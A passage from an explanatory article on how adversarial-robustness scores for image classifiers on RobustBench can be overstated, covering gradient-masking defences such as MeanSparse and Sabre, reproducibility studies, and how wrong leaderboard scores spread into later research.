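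The difference of a few images in clean accuracy could come from a slightly different file, for example one with other thresholds, or from the MeanSparse operator itself. In the earlier example, the operator leaves 0.7000001 unchanged but turns 0.6999999 into 0.5, so a rounding difference between two graphics processors can become a jump of 0.2. A MeanSparse model's predictions might therefore vary across machines more often than an ordinary network's, though nobody appears to have measured this.

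Robust accuracy is better evidence of which model the RaWideResNet-70-16 row describes. The leaderboard lists 72.08%, which matches the June abstract, while the August submission claims 72.78% for the updated model. The simplest explanation is that the maintainers never replaced the June entry. If so, the 68.94% also belongs to the June file, and the August file has no published score under BPDA.

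The same two rows show that a small gap in clean accuracy is a poor guide to the gap under attack. Both models classify three fewer clean images correctly than their authors reported. Under AutoAttack, one model's accuracy matches the August claim to two decimal places, while the other's differs from it by 70 images.

These doubts do not change the verdict on the attack. If the maintainers had tested the wrong file, running AutoAttack again on the right one would give a different number. For the WideResNet-94-16, the authors' AutoAttack score matches the leaderboard's, so the entry passes a re-run but fails re-evaluation with BPDA, which fools the model on another 218 of the 10,000 images. The ℓ2, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet cases are harder to interpret because their drops combine a new attack with a possible change of file. Someone could separate the two by checking whether plain AutoAttack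 on the Model Zoo checkpoints reproduces 87.28%, 44.78% and 62.12%.

### Stable Neural ODE

Stable Neural ODE, an older entry published in 2021, lost more. It also starts from somebody else's network, the WideResNet-70-16 by Rebuffi and colleagues that ranks 11th in the main table. It adds a neural ODE block, which treats the values inside the network as the starting point of a differential equation and passes on the values that the equation leads to. The equation is designed to have stable equilibrium points, so nearby starting values should flow to the same point and a small disturbance should die away.

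This model has 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.7 points more than its base model. Its best known robust accuracy is 64.20%, 2.36 points below the base model's 66.56%. It ranks 16th in the April 2026 table but would rank fifth by AutoAttack score.

The lower score comes from a transfer attack. The tester runs APGD on the base model, whose gradients are reliable, then shows the altered images to the Stable Neural ODE model and counts how many it gets wrong. This attack doesn't need gradients through the differential equation. The images stay within the same limit of 8/255, so every mistake lowers the model's score.

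RobustBench does not explain why AutoAttack did so badly here, but the model's design may be the reason. In the simple equation dz/dt = −z, which has its equilibrium at zero, the gap between two nearby starting values is multiplied by e⁻ᵗ, so less than 1% remains after 5 units of time. The effect of a small change in a pixel and the gradient both shrink by the same factor. A block like this may withstand small disturbances but fail when a larger one, still within the allowed limit, pushes the values towards the wrong equilibrium. The gradient gives an attacker little help in finding such a disturbance.

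AutoAttack's warning worked in this case, and the row has the flag. The transfer attack was possible because the base model's checkpoint was available.

### k-Winners-Take-All

The lowest-scoring of these defences is k-Winners-Take-All, by Xiao and colleagues. It replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10 become 0.90, 0.80, 0 and 0. The third value contributes nothing, so its gradient is zero. But if the attacker raises it from 0.79 to 0.81, it replaces the second, and the output becomes 0.90, 0, 0.81 and 0. In a large network, such swaps happen constantly as the input changes, so a gradient calculated at one point is a poor guide to how the network behaves a short distance away.

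This model prompted AutoAttack's warning after its robust accuracy fell from a reported 52.4% to 18.50% and then, with repeated runs of Square Attack, to 7.40%. Square Attack suits this defence because its random search needs no gradients, and each restart gives it another chance to find a perturbation that the model misclassifies.

RobustBench also mentions a separate adaptive evaluation that reduced a k-Winners-Take-All model's accuracy to 0.16%. The maintainers leave this figure out of the accuracy columns because the evaluation used an adversarially trained ResNet-18, while the listed entry is a DenseNet-121. The result is strong evidence against the method, but it is not a score for the listed checkpoint, though a reader comparing only the names of defences might mistake it for one.

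### Overstated robustness in the original papers

k-Winners-Take-All belongs to a large group of defences whose authors had tested them with attacks that were too weak. When Croce and colleagues analysed 54 CIFAR-10 models from their leaderboard, they found that several published defences had reported robust accuracies far above the AutoAttack results. This agrees with the earlier table by Croce and Hein, in which 13 of 49 models lost more than 10 points.

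Four models near the bottom of the April 2026 table have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, although their authors presented them as ways to improve robustness. Their clean accuracies are 89% to 94%. Two of the four papers appeared at leading conferences, in 2019 and 2020. Under this threat model, the four networks are about as fragile as the undefended network in last place.

The defences that kept their high scores were more conventional. As of 2021, the best entries were still variants of adversarial training with PGD, improved with extra data, early stopping or averaged weights. These changes affect training and leave the finished network with ordinary gradients, so standard attacks work on it as intended.

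Croce and colleagues also cite work by Tramèr and colleagues in which new adaptive attacks broke many defences whose authors had tried to design adaptive attacks themselves. An adaptive attack by a defence's own authors is better than none, but if it fails, they have less reason than a rival to keep looking for one that works.

Most of these older papers used weak attacks of their own, but MeanSparse used the community's standard test, which overstated the result.

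### Can defences overfit to AutoAttack?

Defences can overfit to a fixed, public attack even if nobody cheats. In a hypothetical example, a group builds 20 versions of a defence, each with a true robust accuracy of 60%. AutoAttack overestimates each by a different amount, between 0 and 3 points. The group publishes the version with the highest AutoAttack score, which is close to 63%. This selects for AutoAttack's errors, which the group cannot detect using AutoAttack alone. Across the field, defences whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates will make up a growing share of the top leaderboard entries.

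Croce and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their paper and treat AutoAttack as a starting point. They rank models by best known robust accuracy, run adaptive attacks themselves when AutoAttack raises its warning, and say they will adopt a better standard attack if one consistently beats AutoAttack on many models with a similar amount of computation. In the software guide, they also invite outsiders to submit lower scores through a GitHub template called "New external evaluation(s)".

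The system did correct the MeanSparse scores, and ranking by AutoAttack alone would still put the wrong model first. But it covers few models. In April 2026, 16 of the 99 rows in the main table had a best known score below the AutoAttack score. In 12 of those, the lower score came from the original authors, who had run a stronger attack on their own model. One of the 12 is MixedNUTS, which combines two networks. Its score fell from 70.08% to 69.71% under its authors' adaptive version of AutoAttack. RobustBench does not credit the lower score to the original evaluation in the other four rows: the two MeanSparse models, Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All.

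In the other 83 rows, the two columns are identical. People may have tried stronger attacks and failed, or nobody may have tried. Readers cannot tell which, because the leaderboard lists another attack only if it lowers the score. Publishing failed attempts as well would make the "best known" column much more informative. Croce and colleagues criticised the website robust-ml because volunteers evaluated its defences too rarely. Their own leaderboard has some of the same weakness, although each entry has at least been tested with AutoAttack.

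The automatic warning helps identify the worst cases. The two flagged entries, Stable Neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All, lost 7.08 and 11.10 points. The two MeanSparse models in the same table lost 2.18 and 3.14 points but had no warning. Neighbouring entries near the top are often less than a point apart, so errors too small to trigger the warning can easily change the ranking.

Testing derived models on adversarial images made for their base models would help. Anyone who has attacked the base model already has thousands of these images, and each needs only one forward pass through the new model. This test erased Stable Neural ODE's lead over its base model. It might not have been enough for MeanSparse. A derived model that adds flat regions or jumps to a finished network should also be attacked using substitute gradients before anyone accepts a gain of a point or two. The same applies to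 the method by Chen, Chen and colleagues that sets small values inside an existing network to zero, because this creates flat regions much like those in MeanSparse.

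## Defences whose published code does not support the paper's claim

RobustBench could correct the MeanSparse scores because somebody had the checkpoints and ran another attack on them. Most published defences never reach a leaderboard, so no maintainer has run their code or tested their weights. Anyone who wants to check one has only the paper and whatever code and weights its authors released. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), most venues that offer to check authors' code do so only after accepting the paper.

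### Sabre's impossible results

The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted a paper by Diallo and Patras on a defence called Sabre. Sabre filters noise out of an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Diallo and Patras claim that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeed against Sabre only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, lowered Sabre's robust accuracy to 0% by changing one line of its evaluation code.

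The paper itself contained warning signs. One figure plots accuracy on MNIST digits as the perturbation limit rises to 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, because no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. The model must then give every image the same answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed about 10%. The figure shows far higher accuracy at that limit, about 92.66% according to Carlini's paper and over 60% according to Carlini's blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*.

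The Sabre paper reports 83.57% clean accuracy and 95.68% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD on a dataset of spoken words. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so the second figure must be too high.

Sabre's response was that the grey-image argument is sound in theory but doesn't guarantee that any particular attack will find such an image. That is correct, and it is also why a score under a weak attack is weak evidence of robustness. If the true robust accuracy is at most 10% and an attack only reduces accuracy to 60%, the attack has failed on more than half of the images for which a successful attack exists. For the spoken-word results, the response was that the filter removes more noise when it detects more, so attacked inputs come out cleaner. Carlini answered that, in that case, leaving the inputs unchanged would be a stronger attack than any in the paper.

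### The one-line correction

The fault was in how the evaluation code calculated gradients. It wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, the technique later used to expose MeanSparse, and so treated the filter's output as equal to its input. The filter already had a useful gradient, and the wrapper replaced it with a much worse estimate.

A much simpler, invented filter shows how this can make an attack fail. It replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average. Suppose the model's error rises by 1 for each unit added to the first filtered pixel and falls by 3 for each unit added to the second. Raising the average by one unit raises both filtered pixels by one, which changes the error by 1 − 3 = −2, so the attacker should darken both pixels. With the wrapper, the attack ignores the averaging, so it brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged.

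Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper and reran the original evaluation. Accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3 fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%. Diallo and Patras said they had used BPDA only to ensure that gradients were available regardless of implementation details. But their paper repeatedly describes the defence as end-to-end differentiable, which would make the wrapper unnecessary.

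### Three more versions of Sabre

According to Carlini, the authors accepted that the attack worked but said the released code was incomplete. They then added a component that rounds pixel values to 0 or 1 for MNIST and to one decimal place for CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't mention this rounding. Carlini reports that the authors considered it too minor to describe, even though the defence had no robustness without it.

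Ordinary rounding has a slope of zero, so the new code used a home-made version that was meant to supply a gradient. For a scaled pixel value x and an error coefficient e, the published lines of code simplify to

> output = ⌊x⌋ + (0 or 1) − e · x

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. Between jumps, only the last term changes, so the slope is −e. To raise the output, a gradient-based attack lowers the input, which is the wrong direction. Carlini called this the most extreme gradient masking they had ever seen, and this time added a BPDA wrapper to get around it.

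The authors released two further versions, and Carlini broke both:

| Version of the code | What hid the weakness | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | Unneeded BPDA wrapper | Remove the wrapper | 0% robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Rounding with a backwards slope | Add a wrapper | Attack succeeds on 21% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images |
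| Third, late May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels, with no gradient | Skip the rounding while searching, then restore it | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth, 4 June 2024 | Gradients that raise accuracy, cause unknown | Step in the opposite direction | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

At 21% on MNIST, this version of Sabre did worse than rounding alone, which is one of its own components. Work from 2017 had already measured an attack success rate of 13% for rounding alone. Rounding gives a good deal of protection on this dataset because most pixels are close to black or white, and moving one from 0 to 0.3 makes no difference if the model then rounds it back to 0.

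The CIFAR-10 result for the second version came from a network that Carlini trained with the authors' code, because they had not supplied a checkpoint. They replied that the code still needed a different adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks for details and asked the conference's programme chairs for help, without success. The checkpoint arrived in late May with about 300 changed lines of code.

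The fourth version removed all the rounding. Its authors said that it matched the experiments in the paper, but they had earlier told Carlini several times that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre and that they had left it out of the first release by accident. These statements cannot both be true. The fourth version also did not reproduce the paper's CIFAR-10 result when re-run. Under the authors' own PGD attack, the model scored 100%, while the paper reports 93%. On MNIST, the changes had lowered the released model's clean accuracy to 10%.

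Sabre was evaluated with an attack that was too weak. A corrected evaluation could have fixed that, but the defence also changed each time somebody corrected the evaluation, which made the two failures harder to separate than usual. Nobody outside the group that developed it can therefore say which code produced the published numbers.

### The authors' response

Diallo and Patras published a reply to a draft that criticised the paper's evaluation, but the reply doesn't cover the later attacks. They wrote that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each input, and that designing an attack against Sabre itself was future work. Their definition isn't the usual one, and since their paper describes Sabre as almost equally robust to adaptive and weak attacks, most readers would have understood a much stronger claim than the one they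 had tested.

They also placed attacks without gradients outside their threat model, although a white-box attacker can simply ignore the gradients.

Sabre's comparison with earlier work had a separate problem. The paper reports about 30% robust accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3, whereas the network in the MNIST challenge still had 88% after years of public attacks. Sabre's developers explained that they had trained their comparison network against a 7-step attack instead of the usual 40-step one. This may explain the low figure, but it also makes Sabre's advantage look much larger than it would against a properly trained network.

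Nearly everything public about the private correspondence comes from Carlini, so it is one side's account. The technical case doesn't depend on that account, because Carlini prints the changed lines of code. Some later evidence comes from attacks that Carlini didn't write by hand. When a team including Carlini tested AI agents on three implementations of Sabre, one agent cut accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1% on one implementation and from 87.9% to 18.6% on another. No agent made much progress against the third.

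### How many defences still run

Those tests belong to a wider project. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, set out to collect as many defences against adversarial images as possible, so that they could measure how well AI agents break them. They began with almost every paper posted to a large preprint server over ten years:

| Stage of selection | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers collected | 612,495 |
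| A simple classifier finds papers on adversarial machine learning | Just over 10,000 |
| The language model GPT-4o picks out possible defences | 1,652 |
| Researchers keep definite defences that have public code and differ from one another | 211 |
| The code runs after a few hours of work | 46 |

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations from 40 code repositories, because some papers describe several defences and some defences have more than one implementation.

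The drop from 1,652 papers to 211 is a poor measure of how many authors release code, because GPT-4o let through many papers that were not defences and the researchers removed near-duplicates, such as most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training. Of the 211 defences with public code, 165 (78%) did not run. The usual causes were outdated software libraries and missing instructions for installing dependencies or training a new model. The researchers stressed that they were not accusing these papers of errors, and that in many cases they had failed to build a working software environment.

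The failure rate might be lower for the field as a whole, because variants of adversarial training tend to use standard networks and are probably easier to run than unusual defences. But the unusual defences most need outside testing, and nobody can refute a defence's score without being able to run it.

Code may run without errors and still give wrong results. The benchmark lists an implementation of the DISCO defence at 8.9% accuracy before any attack, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The cause could be a loading error of the kind described earlier or a mistake in the table.

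The AI agents also struggled with old code. In March 2025, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. The best agent broke 11 of the 51 implementations. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the small number of defences that passed the selection is the more lasting result.

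### Reproduction rates in security research

A larger study, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), looked at whether code still gives the published results. It examined 744 papers that involved training a machine-learning model and appeared at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Their subjects include malware detection and password guessing as well as adversarial examples.

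Only 298 of them (40%) had public code. The team tried to run all of it, with these results:

- 166 did not run.
- 66 ran but lacked parameters, files or usable output.
- 11 ran and gave different results.
- 59 ran and gave the same results as the paper.

About 20% of the code releases, or 8% of all the papers, passed. These counts add up to 302 instead of 298. That may be why the study says 44% ran, while *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), which uses the same data, says 46%.

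Time limits probably made the results look somewhat worse. Olszewski and colleagues spent at most an hour getting each program to work, and stopped training after 10 hours even if the instructions specified months. But they counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. For a robust accuracy of 60%, that allows an error of at least 3 points, many times the variation between AutoAttack runs on one checkpoint.

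Only 17% of the code releases included a trained model. For the rest, retraining is the only option.

The study also didn't test whether the code was correct. The first release of Sabre would have counted as a success if it had reproduced the numbers in the paper, even though its wrapper was faulty.

Some conferences now have committees that check released code and award badges. USENIX Security received 114 submissions in 2022 and gave 65 of them its badge for reproduced results. When Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 papers from that year, they agreed with the committee's badges on 15. They found no statistically significant rise in the share of papers with code after the first such committee started in 2020. The 2026 paper on nonrepudiable results goes too far in extending that finding to whether the code works, because the test covered only availability. Code that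 had gone through a committee seemed to work more often, although the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

That paper makes a better point about the lower badges, which is that they certify that the code can produce results but not that it produced the published numbers. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, presented in July 2026, examined 97 releases that had earned the highest badge and found that many were still hard for other researchers to reuse, according to ISI's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026).

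### Training settings that outweigh the method

Retraining is difficult even when the code works, because small differences in settings can matter more than the method being tested. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares the settings used by 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training ranged from 30 to 300 passes through the data. These differences had mostly received little attention in papers and benchmarks.

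Pang and colleagues, who wrote it, then trained the same WideResNet-34-10 network with standard adversarial training and changed only the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy rose by 7.15 points under PGD and 5.76 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy changed by at most 0.27 points. Batch normalisation had a much smaller effect. Creating the training attacks in evaluation mode instead of training mode changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points across six architectures, and by about 1 point in a few other set-ups. Most of the 5-point gap between the TRADES and Rice set-ups therefore came from weight decay.

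If a paper doesn't state the weight decay, a laboratory that retrains its defence may choose the wrong value. If the original value was 0.0005 and the laboratory uses 0.0001, it could lose almost 6 points and conclude that the method doesn't work. Clean accuracy would not reveal the mistake. Differences in weight decay can also make an ineffective method appear to work. A group that trains its new method at 0.0005 and compares it with a baseline trained at 0.0002 starts with an advantage of about 3.5 points, even if the method itself contributes nothing.

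A single training setting can distort a comparison between defences. Changing only the weight decay of TRADES, from 0.0002 to 0.0005, raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 51.85% to 54.64%. The retrained models overtook the previous state of the art in AutoAttack's table, so the older method outperformed later ones that had been published as improvements.

A fair test would train the new method and its baseline with identical settings, several times each. The main tables in *Bag of Tricks* give one figure per setting, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

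More recent work suggests that retraining can also produce scores that are too high. In a 2025 conference paper, Li and colleagues trained models with TRADES over a grid of settings. According to *Auto-ART*'s summary, some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the TRADES balance between clean and robust accuracy lead to gradient masking. A laboratory that used such a combination could match or beat the published score under PGD with a less robust model, and would need a stronger attack to detect the problem.

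### Reproducibility grades without a re-run

In *Auto-ART*, independent researcher Abhijit Talluri grades the reproducibility of nine sources on robustness testing with one to three ticks. One tick means partial reproducibility, for example public code with little documentation, and two mean "mostly reproducible". Three ticks require only public code, data and configuration files. Four sources get three ticks, three get two and two get one.

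Talluri does not report trying to run anything for these grades. RobustBench gets three ticks even though some models are missing from its Model Zoo. The AutoAttack paper also gets three ticks, with the note "Gold standard", even though it mixes original and retrained models. Sabre could have done well on the same scale by late May 2024, when it had public code, a released CIFAR-10 checkpoint and standard datasets.

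The grades are still useful for finding work that someone could try to reproduce. Readers might easily take "fully reproducible" to mean more than that, especially alongside the results from Olszewski and colleagues, who found that four out of five code releases failed to give the published results.

Talluri's *Auto-ART* lists eight assumptions that robustness research relies on without testing, the last of which is that leaderboard checkpoints match the published code. Talluri rates the risk as low to medium and warns that, if the assumption is false, failed replications will spread unnoticed into later comparisons. *Auto-ART* doesn't test the assumption either, although its experiments use ten models from RobustBench and checking their clean accuracy would have been an easy first step.

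## How a wrong score carries over into later research

In later work, researchers mainly use leaderboard entries to copy the scores as baselines, build new models on the checkpoints, test new attacks on them, and fit trends to the scores. Copying can spread a wrong score among people who never download the model, and reusing a checkpoint can spread a wrong file even if nobody quotes its score.

### Baselines copied from a table

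One AutoAttack run can take half a day, so authors usually copy the scores of earlier models instead of measuring them again. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model that now leads the main RobustBench table and claimed a gain of about 3 points. The gain is the difference between the new model's 73.71% and the 71.07% that RobustBench listed for a model by Peng and colleagues. If the older model's true score were 70%, the gain would be 3.7 points, but the new model's score would stay the same.

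Copying scores from other papers works well if their caveats are copied too. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) compares its model's 68.06% robust accuracy with scores that other groups had reported, including 71.28% for Stable Neural ODE. A footnote explains that AutoAttack flagged the 71.28% score and that another attack lowered it to 64.20%. Without the footnote, the new model would seem to trail Stable Neural ODE by 3.2 points, when it leads by 3.9 points against the lower score.

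The same comparison appears to contain a copying mistake. It lists 92.23% clean and 66.58% robust accuracy for a model labelled "Diffusion (DDPM)+TRADES", which suggests training on synthetic images from a diffusion model. RobustBench gives these figures for a model by Rebuffi and colleagues that used extra real images. Their network with the same architecture and one million synthetic images has 88.54% clean and 64.25% robust accuracy. The copied figures therefore seem to belong to another checkpoint, and they overstate the robust accuracy achieved with synthetic data by 2.3 points.

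### Citing 75.28% as the record

By April 2026, RobustBench ranked the strongest MeanSparse model second, with a best known robust accuracy of 73.10%. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still called it the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. The paper compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary networks to measure how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. It takes robust accuracy from the AutoAttack column and names a MeanSparse model as the best in all four tables it covers. Each of those four models has a lower best known robust accuracy than the network it was built from.

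This hardly changes the paper's main result, which concerns clean accuracy. The MeanSparse model is 5.90 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network, and the model that should have ranked first is 5.82 points less accurate. Bunzel also reports a mean clean accuracy of 93.65% for the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models. That matches the mean for the ten models with the highest AutoAttack scores, which include Stable Neural ODE despite its warning. Ranking by best known robust accuracy replaces Stable Neural ODE with another model and lowers the mean to 93.52%.

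The outdated record could do more harm when developers use it as a target. A new defence with a true robust accuracy of 74.5% would beat every best known score in the table, but its developers might think it had fallen short of the record. Bunzel acknowledges relying only on AutoAttack and cautions that robustness to other kinds of change, such as corrupted images, may differ. The paper does not mention that stronger attacks had already lowered some of these scores under the same limit.

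### Trackers that lag behind

Websites that collect benchmark results from many fields can show results that are years out of date. In early May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked Peng and colleagues' 2023 model first on the main RobustBench test, with 71.1%, and omitted the 73.71% model published in 2024. The page listed only three results and dated them all 2026, although the models' own labels are dated 2021 and 2023, so a reader could easily mistake old results for this year's best.

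In June 2026, the top AutoAttack score on Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on CIFAR-10 (L-infinity, epsilon=8/255)* leaderboard was lower still, at 62.8%, for a 2021 model. The leaderboard lists scores and running times for both AutoAttack and another attack called A3, so the data probably come from a paper about attack speed.

Wizwand also lists 59.64% for a model by Zhang and colleagues under a heading that gives the limit as 8/255. RobustBench lists the same score, but with a note that the model was tested at the slightly smaller limit of 0.031.

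### Which top entries share a checkpoint

Derived models create a closer dependency, because they contain another group's weights. Five of the top 16 entries in the April 2026 CIFAR-10 table are built on models that also appear there:

| Base entry | Entries built on it | Evidence for the link | Entries to recheck if the base file is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, WideResNet-94-16 | 2nd (MeanSparse) | RobustBench's note | 1st, 2nd |
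| 4th, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 6th (MixedNUTS), 7th (MeanSparse) | MixedNUTS paper, RobustBench's note | 4th, 6th, 7th |
| 5th, WideResNet-70-16 | 8th (Adaptive Smoothing) | Adaptive Smoothing paper | 5th, 8th |
| 11th, WideResNet-70-16 | 16th (Stable Neural ODE) | RobustBench's note | 11th, 16th |

Only the third of the top eight entries has no such link to another entry. The eight entries contain just four separately trained robust networks.

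Tracing which models an entry builds on requires the papers as well as the leaderboard. The leaderboard lists MixedNUTS as a combination of a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16, and the latter is the architecture of the fifth entry. But *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) names Peng and colleagues' RaWideResNet-70-16 as the robust part. It gives that model's clean accuracy as 93.27%, which matches the fourth entry; the fifth has 93.25%. Anyone relying on the architecture column could therefore fail to recheck MixedNUTS after a fault is found in the fourth entry, or recheck it needlessly after one is found in the fifth.

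MixedNUTS gets nearly all its robustness from that base model. It combines the probabilities from an accurate but fragile network with those from a robust one:

> mixed probability = (1 − α) · fragile network's probability + α · robust network's probability

For CIFAR-10, the robust network's weight, α, is 0.999. Before mixing, a transformation exaggerates the difference between the robust network's confident and unconfident answers. If an attack makes the fragile network assign probability 1 to a wrong class, this adds 0.001 to that class. The correct class still wins if the robust network's transformed probability for it is more than about 0.001 higher than for the wrong class. The robust network therefore determines the prediction for almost every image under attack. The fragile network can still correct it on ordinary images where the robust network is very unsure.

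Adaptive Smoothing uses a small extra network to adjust the balance for each image. It keeps 96.3% of its base model's robust accuracy and removes 29.3% of that model's errors on clean images.

Which results need rechecking depends on the fault. If the Model Zoo contained the wrong weights for the fourth entry, the maintainers would have to test the right file and correct that entry's score. The scores of the two derived models would still be valid for their own files, but their developers' claims about the effect of each method might not be. Bai and colleagues report 69.71% robust accuracy for MixedNUTS and 71.07% for its base model, a drop of 1.36 points. If the base model's figure belonged to different weights, the real drop would be unknown. Someone would have to compare the weights inside MixedNUTS with both versions of the base model, and perhaps rebuild MixedNUTS.

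If a derived model reused faulty loader code, its own score would be wrong too. If AutoAttack had missed a weakness in the base model, that would also be a reason to retest every model derived from it.

A wrong score affects later research less when researchers reuse only the training method. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the method behind the fifth entry but trained new weights. If the fifth entry's file proved wrong, their scores would be unaffected, although they would have had less reason to choose that method.

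Other leaderboards have the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS and one version of Adaptive Smoothing use the same WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and colleagues, so one faulty file could affect both.

### Attack papers that test on the Model Zoo

Researchers who develop attacks often use the Model Zoo as a test set. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) introduces an attack that changes only a few pixels. The paper tests it on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, nine of them from RobustBench. Across 18 main test settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the new attack was significantly stronger than the existing attack sAA in eight and about equally strong in nine.

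This work depends on the files but hardly on their leaderboard scores. One of the networks, XCiT-S12, has 56.14% robust accuracy in the main RobustBench table, but several attacks that changed 20 pixels left it with less than 10%. If the XCiT-S12 file contained the wrong weights, the comparison between attacks would still be fair, because all of them ran on the same network. Only the claim about XCiT-S12's robustness would be wrong.

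A defence that hides its gradients is a bigger problem because it can change which attack looks best. On k-Winners-Take-All, random search did much better than gradient-based attacks. A test set with several such models would favour random search, even if it does worse on most networks.

Derived models also make the set of models used to test an attack look more varied than it is. An attack that succeeds on the top eight CIFAR-10 entries has succeeded on only four separately trained robust networks. Researchers could report results by base model, or include only one model from each family.

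### Tutorials tied to an old version

Tutorials often fix the version of a library so that the example keeps working. SecML's *Testing attacks against RobustBench models* tells readers to install RobustBench version 0.1, load the Carmon2019Unlabeled model, and attack a picture of a cat. The model classifies the altered picture as a dog.

Pinning the RobustBench version preserves the loader code, including any mistakes that the maintainers corrected later. Reproducing the tutorial's result therefore confirms that the old code still behaves the same way, but not that it was right. The tutorial also installs SecML without a version number, and RobustBench downloads the weights separately, so SecML or the weights could change while the RobustBench code stays the same.

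The example could also mislead someone who used it as a template for an evaluation. It loads a model trained for the ℓ∞ limit and attacks it under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. That is fine for showing how the software works, but the result can't be compared with the model's score in the main table.

### Trend lines and scaling laws

A trend line through the leaderboard can change a lot with the choice of column. This table takes the highest score for each venue year from RobustBench's April 2026 table:

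| Year | Highest AutoAttack score | Highest best known score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 71.28% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 75.28% | 73.71% |

Stable Neural ODE's overestimated AutoAttack score hides two years of progress. The best model of 2023 falls just short of that score, so progress seems to stop after 2021. The record actually rises by 4.5 points between 2021 and 2023 when each model is judged by its best known score.

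A test question for language models by Carlini also includes an old copy of the table, with Peng and colleagues' model in first place. The task is to identify the best defence of each year. The sample answer gives 69.71% for 2024, while the later table gives 73.71%. The old copy does no harm in the test, which needs a fixed answer, but that answer is no longer accurate as a statement about the field.

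Scaling laws, which predict performance from the amount of computation or data, are less exposed if researchers fit them to their own models. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, mention the leaderboard's rise from 44% to 71% as background, but they trained 320 models for the analysis itself. They grouped the models by training computation, took the best one in each group and fitted

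> robust accuracy = C · (computation)^α

with α of about 0.01. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies robust accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. A wrong file in the Model Zoo could not affect this fit.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained every model themselves, which exposed them to a different error. When they trained a WideResNet-70-16 with a published set-up, they got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58% and could not find the reason. If every model had lost the same fraction of its accuracy, C would change but α would not. If only the largest models had fallen short, α would be too low. As a rough illustration, suppose the computation varies by a factor of 100 and only the score at the top end rises from 59.92% to 63.58%. α would then more than double, from the published 0.01 to about 0.023, though adding computation would still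 be an inefficient way to gain robustness.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted their scaling laws to their own networks, which had between 6 million and 316 million weights, and predict from them that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They used the leaderboard to choose a training method and a score to beat, so a mistake there would affect their claim of a new record much more than it would affect this prediction.

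### Why the top score tends to be too high

Even without any mistakes, picking the highest of many scores favours models that were lucky. Suppose ten models all have a true robust accuracy of 70%, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.44 points, about the sampling error for 10,000 images. The errors average zero across all ten models, but the highest score probably belongs to a model with a positive error. For normally distributed errors, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

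> expected excess of the top score = 1.54 × 0.44 ≈ 0.68 points

With 100 models, the multiplier is about 2.51 and the excess about 1.1 points. On new images, the winner's score would fall back to 70% on average.

The effect on RobustBench is smaller because all the models are tested on the same images, so only the part of the error that differs between models affects which one ranks first. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 0.34 points.

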